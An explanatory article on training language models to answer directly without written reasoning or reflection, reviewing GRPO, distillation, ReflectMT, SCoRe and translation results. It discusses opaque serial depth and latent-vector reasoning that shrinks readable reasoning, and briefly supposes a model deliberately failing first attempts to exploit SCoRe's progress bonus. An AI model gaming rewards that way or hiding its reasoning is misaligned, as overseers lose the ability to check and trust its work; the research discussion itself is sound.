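# Training reflection into direct answers: how models learn to skip visible reasoning, and what is lost

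## What it means to train reflection into direct answers

A large language model often gives a better answer if it first writes out its reasoning, or if it criticises and revises its first attempt. The extra text takes time to generate and costs money, so since at least 2021 researchers have looked for ways to train a model to answer directly, with no reasoning text first, as well as it previously could only through written reasoning or reflection. This training is usually called internalisation. If it works, users get answers sooner and for less money, but they have less text to read if they want to check how the model reached them.

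### Tokens, passes and written reasoning

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. To choose the next token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which performs a fixed set of arithmetic operations. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 passes, one after another. Providers charge by the token. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, one respondent gave the example of a model that uses 3,000 tokens to reason and 300 to answer. The customer pays for both, about 3,300 output tokens in total.

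Explicit reasoning, or chain of thought, is text in which a model works through a problem, usually before giving its answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, illustrates it with a request for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. Each token can draw on the earlier ones, so the text works as a scratch pad. It often includes words that express doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe".

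Reflection is a narrower term for text in which a model criticises an attempt it has already made (the first draft) so that it can revise it. Rejecting 5 and 5 is a small piece of reflection inside a longer trace, but a model can also write a complete draft and then reflect on it. In *ReflectMT*, a study of machine translation, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call reasoning before the answer "pre-thinking" and reflection after it "post-thinking". The order affects how much computation is needed, because when a finished draft comes first, software can drop everything after it and still have something to deliver.

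Writing out reasoning helps a model partly because of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. During a pass, results move up through the layers and never back down. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed, but layer 1 cannot use what layer 20 computed until the model has turned that result into a token and read it back in. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the result of the one before, that a model can perform between two pieces of readable text. The bound was 4,490 operations for the smallest of the Gemma 3 models they examined, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion.

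A longer prompt hardly changes these figures. In the formula for the 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the length of the text adds eight operations. But each token the model writes adds another full pass, so a hundred tokens of reasoning allow a chain of operations up to about a hundred times as long. The architecture sets these upper limits, and a trained model may use much less.

Written text can also help when a task doesn't need a long chain of operations. For example, a critique of a translation may point out that a phrase is an idiom, and that is enough to correct the error. The model had only failed to use relevant knowledge the first time.

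### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Most of the training schemes that try to internalise reflection use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs. The model answers a prompt, a program or a second model gives the answer a score (the reward), and an update to the network's weights makes well-scored outputs more likely. The raw score is a poor guide, since 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and weak on an easy one. An older method called PPO handles this by training another network, often of similar size, to predict the reward to expect. Shao and colleagues did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Their method samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest of its group. For an output with reward rᵢ in a group of n, the normalised advantage is

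Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model produces four translations of one sentence and a judge scores them 0.84, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.56. The mean is 0.70, and the differences from it are +0.14, +0.02, −0.02 and −0.14. The squares of those differences average 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.10 and the advantages are +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The update makes the tokens of the best translation a good deal more likely and those of the worst a good deal less likely, and barely touches the two in the middle.

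To calculate the standard deviation, the example divides the sum of the squared differences by the number of outputs, as does the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model. Dividing by one fewer is also common, and would give advantages of ±1.21 and ±0.17, with the same ranking. If all four translations scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about quality from that prompt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

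In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an output receives the same advantage. If the output contains a draft, a critique and a revision, training reinforces or discourages all three equally, whichever part the judge scored. What the model learns therefore depends largely on which part the developer chooses to score. Training favours outputs that end well if the revision is rewarded, or start well if the draft is. To prevent abrupt changes in the model, GRPO also limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

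The method has known biases. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every output succeeds or nearly every output fails, as Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone correct output gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each correct output when half the group is right. The original objective also averages over the tokens of each output, so the penalty per token for a bad answer shrinks as the answer gets longer, which works against a developer who wants fewer tokens. A later variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias of this kind towards longer responses, according to *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternatives to the GRPO loss.

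### Distillation and self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. The student can copy the teacher's text, or it can match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. The teacher is often a bigger model. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student start out as the same model, but the teacher has an advantage because its prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution, feedback on a failed attempt, or a reflection. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call this information privileged, because the student will not normally receive it when deployed. The student sees the prompt without this information and learns to predict what the teacher produces with it. GRPO can't reinforce a good output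 until the model happens to sample one, whereas a self-teacher's probabilities can show which token is better at each step.

### Three routes to cheaper output

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes critiques by when they are applied. A critique applied while the model is in use redirects one response and leaves the weights unchanged. Internalisation depends on applying critiques during training, which alters every later response.

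One approach is to reward the first draft. Li and colleagues, for example, train a model to translate, reflect and revise, then shift the reward towards the first translation. In use, their software ends generation as soon as that translation is complete. The model has not learned to stop there and would otherwise continue into the reflection, so Li and colleagues describe what it has internalised as translation knowledge.

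Another method, used in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trains the model on its corrected attempts. The model tries a task, gets feedback, reflects and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training teaches the model to produce it directly from the original prompt, without the reflection, so no software has to cut anything off.

The third route is to stop the reasoning early, once the answer appears settled. The model skips the text it would have written after that point, but its answer still depends on the reasoning before it. The other two routes are more ambitious because they are meant to remove reflection altogether, which requires evidence that the model can manage without it.

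### Hidden reasoning and reasoning in vectors

A short reply does not show that a model has internalised its reasoning, because the provider may be hiding the reasoning text. Raschka notes that OpenAI has hidden most of this text from users since o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide explains that reasoning tokens are not visible through the API, but they still take up room in the model's context and customers are billed for them. The model still computes with the hidden text, and OpenAI can still read it.

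A model can also reason in vectors instead of words. Inside the network, each token is a vector, a long list of numbers, and the last layer's output is also a vector until the model converts it into a token. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes latent reasoning as feeding the model a sequence of such vectors in place of text. In Coconut, a 2024 design, the last layer's output at one step becomes the input at the next. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) blends that output with the token the model has just written, so the model still writes words, but the next step receives more information than the token alone provides. Its written reasoning often gets shorter, although Raschka reports that in a 1-billion-parameter model the shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

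Both designs send a late layer's result back to the bottom of the stack without first turning it into a readable word, so the chain of unreadable computation can grow with every step. Internalising reasoning in an ordinary transformer does not add such a path. The model must produce the first token of a direct answer in a single pass. Each later token gets another pass, which can read the part of the answer already written, so a forty-token translation takes forty passes. A one-word answer to a sum leaves almost no room for this extra computation.

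### Context distillation and Constitutional AI

The training idea is older than today's reasoning models. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had a prompt that made a model behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but it took up context and computing power with every use. So they trained the model to behave the same way without the prompt. Contractors who tried the trained model seemed to notice a small loss of quality.

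A year later the same company applied a similar idea to the model's own corrections. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite it. The rewrite called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They collected four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, picking at random from 16 written principles each time. They then trained a fresh model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, leaving out the critiques and mixing in ordinary helpful answers. The new model gave answers like the revised ones directly. Human raters found it less harmful than the helpful-only model, but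 also less helpful.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking models to revise without writing one first. Small models did worse, but skipping the critique made no noticeable difference for large ones. The critiques were also often inaccurate or overstated. In large models, most of the benefit seems to have come from the request to revise rather than from the critique.

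### Knowledge or computation

The wifi case is well suited to internalisation because training only has to transfer knowledge. Once the model has learned that requests of this kind call for a refusal with reasons, it can apply that knowledge without writing out any reasoning. Other reflection produces intermediate results that the next step needs, such as a carried digit or the outcome of testing a case. Without that text, the model has to perform the steps within the remaining forward passes, so training would have to replace computation.

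Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, tried distilling both knowledge and computation. For knowledge, they distilled task instructions into a model that then saw only the raw input. Its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, while the teacher, which could read the instructions, scored 43.4. For computation, they taught T5-small, a small language model, to add numbers of up to eight digits on a written scratch pad, with 93% accuracy. They then trained a copy on the final answers alone. Accuracy on eight-digit sums without the scratch pad rose from 0% to 94.7%, using an eighth as many tokens as with it.

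For this task, that is probably computation moving inside the network. But the same procedure raised TK-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 11 billion parameters, only from 1% to 17%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Snell and colleagues mixed the larger model's 10,000 addition examples with 65,536 examples of other tasks to protect its existing skills. Eight-digit addition also needs at most eight carries in a row, so the result is weak evidence about problems that need hundreds of dependent steps.

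*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) refines the depth measure described above and defines it so that ordinary distillation and reinforcement learning leave it unchanged. Such training can change how a network uses its layers but does not add any, which is a reason to expect a limit on how far a model can do without reflection. That limit should depend on how much step-by-step work the reflection was doing and how much of the network's depth was unused. Better direct answers alone do not show whether the model has learned something it did not know or is now silently carrying out the steps it used to write down.

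## How reinforcement learning rewards the first draft and drops the reflection

Translation is a good task for internalising reflection, because a critique mostly supplies knowledge and rarely the intermediate results of a long calculation. ReflectMT (Li and colleagues at Xiamen University and Tencent, April 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model in two stages. The first stage rewards the revised translation, and the second rewards the draft.

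### Where the reflections come from

Translation datasets pair sentences with finished translations and leave out the corrections. Li and colleagues generated these corrections by prompting DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to play two roles. The Translator put an English sentence into Chinese. The Reflector scored the result from 0 to 100 for accuracy, fluency and fit with the context, and suggested improvements. The Translator then revised the translation and the Reflector scored it again, until a version scored at least 90 or they had completed five rounds. About 78% of the training examples took one or two rounds, while 12% took all five.

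One round of feedback and revision raised the score for a translation of "wigs on the green", a British idiom for a fierce dispute, from 65 to 85. The Translator first used a colloquial Chinese expression for making a scene. The Reflector's feedback was that this was too informal and missed part of the implication. The next version used a phrase meaning a descent into chaos.

The researchers threw out examples that were badly formatted, ended with a score below 40 or got worse on revision. The training set has 11,389 sentences from news, slang and literary sources. Each example holds only one draft, one reflection and one revision, so they kept the first and last translations and had a language model merge the comments from every round into a single reflection. They gave this model both translations, but not the English source, and told it to include only the comments that lead from the first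 version to the last. ReflectMT therefore learns from reflections that were written with the final translation in view and that leave out the false starts.

The finished examples have four labelled parts: the answer (the first draft), the reflection, a yes or no on whether the draft needs revision, and the final answer. When no revision is needed, the final answer repeats the draft. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate complete examples. This supervised training taught it to produce the format. For reinforcement learning, they gave it only English sentences, with no reference translations.

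### The reward in each stage

Both stages of reinforcement learning use GRPO, with eight outputs per sentence. DeepSeek-V3 returns as the judge and scores the draft, the final translation and the reflection. Dividing by 100 gives s_init, s_fin and r_refl, each between 0 and 1. The total reward for an output is

R = r_form + w_trans r_trans + w_post (r_refl + r_imp)

| Term | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
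| r_form (format) | 1 if all four parts appear in order, otherwise 0 | the same |
| r_trans (translation quality) | (s_init + s_fin) / 2 | s_init |
| r_refl (quality of the reflection) | judge's score | the same |
| r_imp (improvement) | s_fin − s_init, or 0 if there is no gain | the same |
| w_trans | 3 | 5 |
| w_post | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues chose the weights by trying several settings on validation data and keeping the best for each stage. In an earlier version of their paper, they weighted reflection and improvement separately and capped the improvement term once the gain passed a threshold.

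They don't spell out what the weights imply, but it follows from the formulas. Take a correctly formatted output whose revision improves the draft. In stage 1 the reward is

R = 1 + 1.5 (s_init + s_fin) + 1.5 (r_refl + s_fin − s_init) = 1 + 3 s_fin + 1.5 r_refl

The draft's score cancels, so all that counts is how good the translation is at the end and how good the reflection is. In stage 2 the same output earns

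R = 1 + 5 s_init + 0.5 (r_refl + s_fin − s_init) = 1 + 4.5 s_init + 0.5 s_fin + 0.5 r_refl

and the draft outweighs the final version nine to one.

Suppose one output has a draft that scores 0.70 and a revision that scores 0.85, while another has a draft that scores 0.85 and is left unchanged. Both reflections score 0.6. In stage 1, both outputs receive a reward of 4.45. In stage 2, the revised output receives 4.875 and the unchanged one receives 5.55, so only in stage 2 does the update favour the better first draft.

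Stage 2 doesn't penalise revision. Leaving the 0.70 draft unrevised would have earned 4.80, slightly less than revising it. But the revision adds only 0.075 to the reward, while writing the better draft in the first place adds 0.75. A revision that makes the translation worse doesn't lower the stage 2 reward, because the improvement term can't go below zero and the final score isn't used anywhere else in the reward.

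The reflection term gives the model a reason to write a full critique even when the draft needs none. The judge is instructed to give a bare statement that the translation is correct at most 10 out of 100, and to give more than 50 only for deep analysis and a discussion of alternatives. Raising a reflection's score from 10 to 60 adds 0.75 to the reward in stage 1, the same as a 25-point improvement in the final translation. In stage 2, it has the same effect as a 5-point improvement in the draft. In one training example, the reflection on a headline about humanitarian challenges in Africa finds no significant problem, proposes adding the word "urgent" anyway, and then concludes that no revision is needed.

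### Software does the stopping

In stage 2, the model must still produce all four parts to earn the format point. Li and colleagues kept this requirement to stabilize training and stop the model from forgetting the format. As a result, ReflectMT never learns to stop after the draft, so software has to end generation at the answer's closing tag. Otherwise, the model would generate about 290 more tokens per sentence on the researchers' own test set.

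By the end of training, those extra tokens almost never change anything. Every 50 steps during stage 2, Li and colleagues disabled the cut-off and counted revisions on 2,000 test sentences. Revisions fell from 578 (28.9%) at the start to 14 (0.7%) at step 330. They fell from 295 to 12 on the hardest sentences and from 65 to zero on the easy ones. The researchers take the decline as a sign that the model has absorbed what it used to learn from reflecting.

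Anyone who wants a critique can let the model continue after it drafts the translation. But the draft cannot have depended on a critique written afterward, and the critique comments on the translation without recording how the model produced it.

### Post-Completion Learning

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, had tried a related design at ByteDance nine months earlier. Their model reasons, answers, writes an evaluation of its answer and then predicts its own reward. A special marker between the answer and the evaluation replaces the end-of-sequence token, which a model normally writes to signal that it has finished. The model learns to write this marker, and in use the software stops generation there, although, as with ReflectMT, the model would otherwise continue. This removes only the self-assessment and keeps the reasoning before the answer,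 so the method does not produce direct answers.

Each training batch mixes supervised and reinforcement learning. In the supervised part, the model imitates worked solutions from the dataset and evaluations written by GPT-4.1. Fei and colleagues kept evaluations that correctly judged whether the answer was right, including evaluations of wrong answers. The reinforcement part uses GRPO with rewards for a correct answer, proper format, and consistency. The consistency reward is 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual reward.

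When the format is correct, these rewards add up to 3 points for a right answer that the model judges to be right and 1 for a wrong answer that it judges to be right. A wrong answer that it judges to be wrong gets 2, the same as a right answer that it judges to be wrong. Since GRPO applies one advantage to the whole output, a wrong solution can become more likely because an accurate assessment follows it.

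On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, accuracy averaged over three small models was 67.9%, compared with 64.5% for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of inference, it rose from 70.6% to 75.1%. The StrategyQA test set has only about 230 questions, so that difference is around ten questions per model. The average on MathQA rose by 1.1 points, nearly all of it from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The other two barely changed, and Fei and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to benefit on complex material.

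Their ablations, which removed one component at a time, help show where the gain on GSM8K comes from. A baseline that ran both kinds of training together, as their method does, scored 64.9%. Having the model write an evaluation, without training it to be accurate, raised the score to 65.9%. The full method scored 66.1% without the consistency reward and 67.0% without the GPT-4.1 evaluations. Most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding accurate self-assessment, though the differences between these scores are small.

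### Does learning to judge improve the answer?

Discarding a model's judgement of its own answer makes sense only if learning to write the judgement changes the answer that comes first. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested this with separate rewards or losses for the answer and the judgement, so that a good judgement no longer counts in favour of a bad answer. In one experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model continued passages of web text, some of them unsafe, and then judged whether its continuation was safe. Even before anyone used these judgements, an average of 94.6% of its continuations were safe across five safety tests, compared with 91.1% for a model trained without the judgement.

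On the hardest of the five tests, Tan and colleagues repeated the training with the judgement loss switched off. This made almost no difference when the model generated a single continuation, which was safe 54.5% of the time without the loss and 54.0% with it. Training the judgement helped much more when the model used its verdicts to choose among eight continuations, raising the share of safe choices from 47.5% to 73.5%. But a system that chooses this way has to generate the judgements, which internalisation is supposed to make unnecessary.

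Training a model to judge its own answers can also fail without making those answers worse. As Tan and colleagues' model became safer, nearly every continuation it had to judge was safe, so it learned to answer "safe" whatever it had written. On a validation set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, it labelled fewer than 10% as unsafe. They fixed this by training its judgements only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation, which brought the accuracy of those judgements to about 86%.

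In one experiment, Qwen3 4B learned to solve maths problems and then state how confident it was. Its accuracy averaged 79.1% over five benchmarks, against 78.0% for a model trained only to solve. It was higher on three benchmarks and slightly lower on the other two, so the extra task did little harm and may have helped slightly. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to judge maths solutions judged answers to graduate-level science questions with 51.8% accuracy, about chance.

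Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, went further and rewarded only the judging. Their models attempted maths problems, a program marked the attempts, and training rewarded the models for telling right from wrong. No reward ever depended on solving a problem. Even so, accuracy over six benchmarks came close to that of models trained to solve, and the solutions were much shorter:

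| Qwen2.5 model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
| 3 billion parameters | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
| 7 billion parameters | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

The judge scored lower than the solver on some benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On AIME25, a hard competition, the 7-billion-parameter judge solved 11.7% of problems and the solver solved 18.1%. On AMC, the judge solved 59.7% and the solver 65.3%. Short solutions may be adequate for most problems but not for the hardest.

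Chen and colleagues also argue that the effect runs only one way, because learning to solve problems did not teach their models to judge solutions. Their results clearly support this for the two smaller models. For the largest, however, training on solutions raised accuracy at judging another model's work by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training on judgement. Alternating the two kinds of training brought average accuracy at that size to 40.3%, the highest of the methods they tried. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for a large reasoning model. When its progress in solving stalls, the model starts a phase of judging its own attempts. The developers found that this sped up training and improved the model's solutions.

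*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains a model to write reflections on its own experience, using supervised learning on the reflection text alone. The actions are not training targets, and no reflection is carried into later attempts, so any improvement in the model's actions must come through its weights rather than from reading a reflection.

These experiments make it plausible that learning to criticise an answer changes how a model produces one. The effect on the first answer is mostly a few points, and in the safety experiment it disappeared in the closest comparison. ReflectMT does not rely on this effect alone, because its second stage rewards the draft directly.

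### SCoRe and the case for keeping the correction

ReflectMT aims for a model that gets the draft right and then finds nothing to correct. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind regarded a good first attempt followed by no real correction as a failure, which they called behaviour collapse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they wanted a model that would improve on its first attempt without outside feedback. Models not trained to do this were bad at it. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems at the first attempt, but only 41.4% after it was told there might be an error and asked for a new solution.

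Supervised training on examples of correction mostly made the model cautious about changing its answers. In one version it scored 55.0% on both attempts and never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second attempt made both attempts more accurate but did not widen the gap between them. Kumar and colleagues explain that the model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct its first attempt or by learning to get the first attempt right and repeat it. They argue that only learning to correct carries over to new problems, and that the ordinary reward does not favor it.

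Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards the second attempt and penalises any change in the first, which keeps the model supplied with mistakes to correct. The second rewards both attempts, r₁ and r₂, and adds a bonus α(r₂ − r₁) for progress. Leaving aside the penalties for drifting from the original model, the rewards add up to

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α) r₁ + (1 + α) r₂

With α = 1, the first attempt cancels out of the reward, just as the draft does in ReflectMT's first stage. The two formulas treat an improved draft the same way, except for a factor of 1.5 and ReflectMT's extra terms for format and reflection. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1. If α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3, two right answers score 2, and a right answer followed by a wrong one scores −1. A model could in principle exploit this by getting the first attempt wrong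 on purpose, but first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| First attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Whether collapse is a failure depends on which attempt the user will get. Training on the first attempt alone gave the best first attempts, so a developer who plans to use only the first attempt doesn't need SCoRe. But SCoRe's corrected answers were 2.6 points better than the best first attempts, even though first attempts already include written reasoning. The second attempt helped more in programming. On HumanEval, a set of coding tasks, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, while its first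 attempts were no better than those of the untrained model. In these experiments, training did not make first attempts as accurate as second attempts.

Behaviour collapse could also explain the fall in ReflectMT's revisions. The model may have run out of errors to correct, as Li and colleagues suggest, or it may have stopped correcting them once the reward for doing so had become tiny. The drafts did improve, and ended up scoring higher than the revised translations from stage 1. But their average on the same test set was 82.55 on GRF, a scale from 0 to 100 on which GPT-4o rates translations without a reference. If every draft except the 14 that were revised had scored 90 or more, the average would have been at least 89. The model must therefore have left many drafts unrevised that had room for improvement, whereas at the start of stage 2 it had revised more than half of the sentences in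 the medium and difficult groups. Some of the fall is probably collapse. This doesn't harm the user when software discards the reflection anyway, but it makes the disappearance of revisions weak evidence of internalisation, much weaker than the quality of the drafts.

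## How good and how cheap the direct translations are

ReflectMT's first drafts use very few tokens, and from English into Chinese they score about as well as translations other models produce after long reasoning. On WMT24, a test set from a yearly machine translation competition, the drafts averaged 86.16 out of 100 on GPT-4o's GRF rating and used an average of 47.57 tokens per sentence. Li and colleagues compared them with translations from several models that reason before translating. They also prompted these models to draft, reflect and revise, and scored the revision ("with reflection" below).

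| System | GRF on WMT24 | Output tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from which ReflectMT started | 69.51 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with reflection | 85.33 | 209 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.56 | 654 |
| Qwen3-8B with reflection | 85.92 | 787 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.03 | 605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with reflection | 85.61 | 1,069 |
| ReflectMT, first draft only | 86.16 | 48 |

Qwen3-8B with reflection scores 0.24 points lower than ReflectMT and writes more than 16 times as many tokens. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 both date from the first half of 2025, so they are no longer strong baselines. Qwen2.5-14B, which is twice ReflectMT's size but had no special training for this task, uses 209 tokens and scores less than a point below ReflectMT.

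### How secure the lead is

Li and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with two more random seeds. The three runs scored 86.16, 86.05 and 85.97, so the headline figure is the best of the three. Even the lowest beats Qwen3-8B with reflection, but only by 0.05. They also ran paired bootstrap tests, which resample the test sentences many times to see how often a lead disappears. The lead over DeepSeek-R1 with reflection was significant on WMT24 (p = 0.015) and on their own 2,000-sentence test set (p = 0.0053). They ran no such test against Qwen3-8B with reflection, whose score is closer.

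DeepSeek-V3 supplied the rewards, so the model may partly have learned what that judge happens to score highly. When Qwen-72B replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the judge in training, the WMT24 score fell to 85.63, level with DeepSeek-R1 with reflection and below Qwen3-8B with reflection. The retrained model still scored higher than both on Li and colleagues' own test set and on FLORES-200, another standard benchmark.

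In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training a model only on a learned measure of meaning raised that measure, but BLEU, which counts overlap with a human reference translation, fell rapidly. The model had begun to paraphrase vaguely and copy words from the source. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model translating into Chinese showed a similar pattern. The learned score used as its reward rose from 63.4 to 72.1, while BLEU fell from 31.1 to 23.1. Li and colleagues give no BLEU scores for ReflectMT, so readers can't check it for this pattern.

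Li and colleagues also report two other automatic measures, and ReflectMT does better on both on WMT24. MetricX-24 estimates errors on a scale from 0 (best) to 25, and ReflectMT scores 2.10 against 2.51 for Qwen3-8B with reflection. On CometKiwi, where higher is better, ReflectMT scores 79.86 and Qwen3-8B 79.66. But how much reflection appears to add depends on the measure. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to think before translating when a sentence seemed to need it. On WMT24, this version scores almost seven points below ReflectMT on GRF, but its MetricX-24 score of 2.15 is nearly the same as ReflectMT's.

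Two bilingual researchers also scored 150 sentences from the team's own test set without knowing which system had produced which translation. ReflectMT averaged 91.34 and DeepSeek-R1 with reflection averaged 89.99. The gap was 0.6 points for one rater and 2.1 for the other, and their agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.58. Human scores for translations vary widely. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between English and Chinese, and the scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If the two raters' scores varied that much, and independently, the standard error of the difference between the systems would be about 1.3 points, as large as the difference. This is only a rough guide, because a rater's overall strictness affects both systems equally. The human scores make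 it unlikely that ReflectMT is much worse than DeepSeek-R1, but they are weak evidence that it is better.

### Where written reflection still wins

Li and colleagues also trained ReflectMT in three other directions. Each cell gives ReflectMT's GRF score, then that of DeepSeek-R1 with reflection.

| Direction | Own test set | WMT23 | WMT24 | FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 82.55 / 81.15 | 89.48 / 89.79 | 86.16 / 85.61 | 91.42 / 90.50 |
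| Chinese to English | 90.35 / 90.02 | 91.13 / 92.26 | 90.07 / 91.39 | 95.56 / 94.64 |
| English to Russian | none | 83.75 / 83.07 | 78.38 / 81.50 | 87.01 / 83.75 |
| English to German | none | 80.83 / 80.13 | 77.10 / 78.66 | 78.46 / 79.32 |

ReflectMT leads on eight of the fourteen and trails on six. On WMT24, the source of the headline result, it trails in every direction except English to Chinese. The widest gap is in Russian, where DeepSeek-R1 scores 81.28 even without the prompt to reflect. On these three WMT24 sets, DeepSeek-R1 with reflection wrote 13 to 35 times as many tokens as ReflectMT, so a user who cares about cost might still prefer ReflectMT.

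Only two of the six losses, Russian on WMT24 and German on FLORES-200, are also losses on both MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. ReflectMT's biggest win by GRF is 3.26 points on Russian FLORES-200, but there the two systems are almost level on MetricX-24 and DeepSeek-R1 is slightly ahead on CometKiwi. Differences of a point or two on GRF are probably too small to rank these systems.

### What improved the drafts

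The near-disappearance of revisions in stage 2 could just mean that the model had stopped correcting itself, so the drafts are the better test. They improved at each stage, and the gap between draft and final version all but closed:

| WMT24, English to Chinese | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 80.82 | 83.15 |
| After stage 1 | 83.39 | 84.55 |
| After stage 2 | 86.16 | 86.19 |

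The drafts from stage 2 scored 1.61 points higher than the revisions from stage 1. This improvement may not have come from the reflection, since stage 2 mostly rewards a good first translation, and a model that had never reflected could be trained on the same reward.

Li and colleagues tested part of this on their own test set. They trained one model to go straight from the source sentence to the final translation, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and it scored 78.62. The full model after stage 1 scored 79.73 for its drafts and 80.51 for its final versions. They credit the whole process of translating, reflecting and revising with the 1.89-point gain from 78.62 to 80.51. But ReflectMT's users receive the draft, for which the gain is 1.11 points.

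ReflectMT improved by 9.03 points on this test set, from 73.52 to 82.55. Direct training accounts for 5.10 of those points, learning to reflect added another 1.11 by the end of stage 1, and stage 2 added the remaining 2.82. The direct-translation model never received an equivalent of stage 2, so the benefit of reflection is 1.11 points if extra training would have helped that model just as much, and 3.93 if it would not have helped at all. Testing this would only require training Li and colleagues' existing direct-translation model further.

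In the ablations of supervised training, including the critique improved the revisions but not the drafts. Drafts scored 76.35 when the model learned to write a draft, a critique and a revision, and slightly higher, 76.85, when it learned to write only the draft and revision. Revisions scored 77.26 with the critique and 76.49 without it.

*MT-R1-Zero* comes closest to providing the missing control. It describes reinforcement learning on a similar amount of data (13,130 examples) with another 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in two versions, only one of which had to think before translating. From English into Chinese, the version with thinking scored 76.4 on XCOMET, a learned quality score, and the version without it scored 76.0, compared with 74.3 for supervised training. On literary text, their averages over three measures were 56.1 and 55.8, against 51.6. Nearly all of the improvement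 came from reinforcement learning rather than from thinking. The thinking came before the translation, though, so the result doesn't settle what a critique written afterwards would add.

Jungo and An (2026), in *The Price of Reasoning*, show that dropping the reasoning can also do harm. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 models on Swiss legal translation, switching thinking on or off separately for training and for use. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter model on about 18,100 sentence pairs, scored with COMET, another learned measure:

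| Thinking in training | Thinking in use | COMET | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 81.66 | 1.05 million |
| No | Yes | 82.32 | 20.67 million |
| Yes | No | 80.80 | 2.00 million |
| Yes | Yes | 82.50 | 6.27 million |

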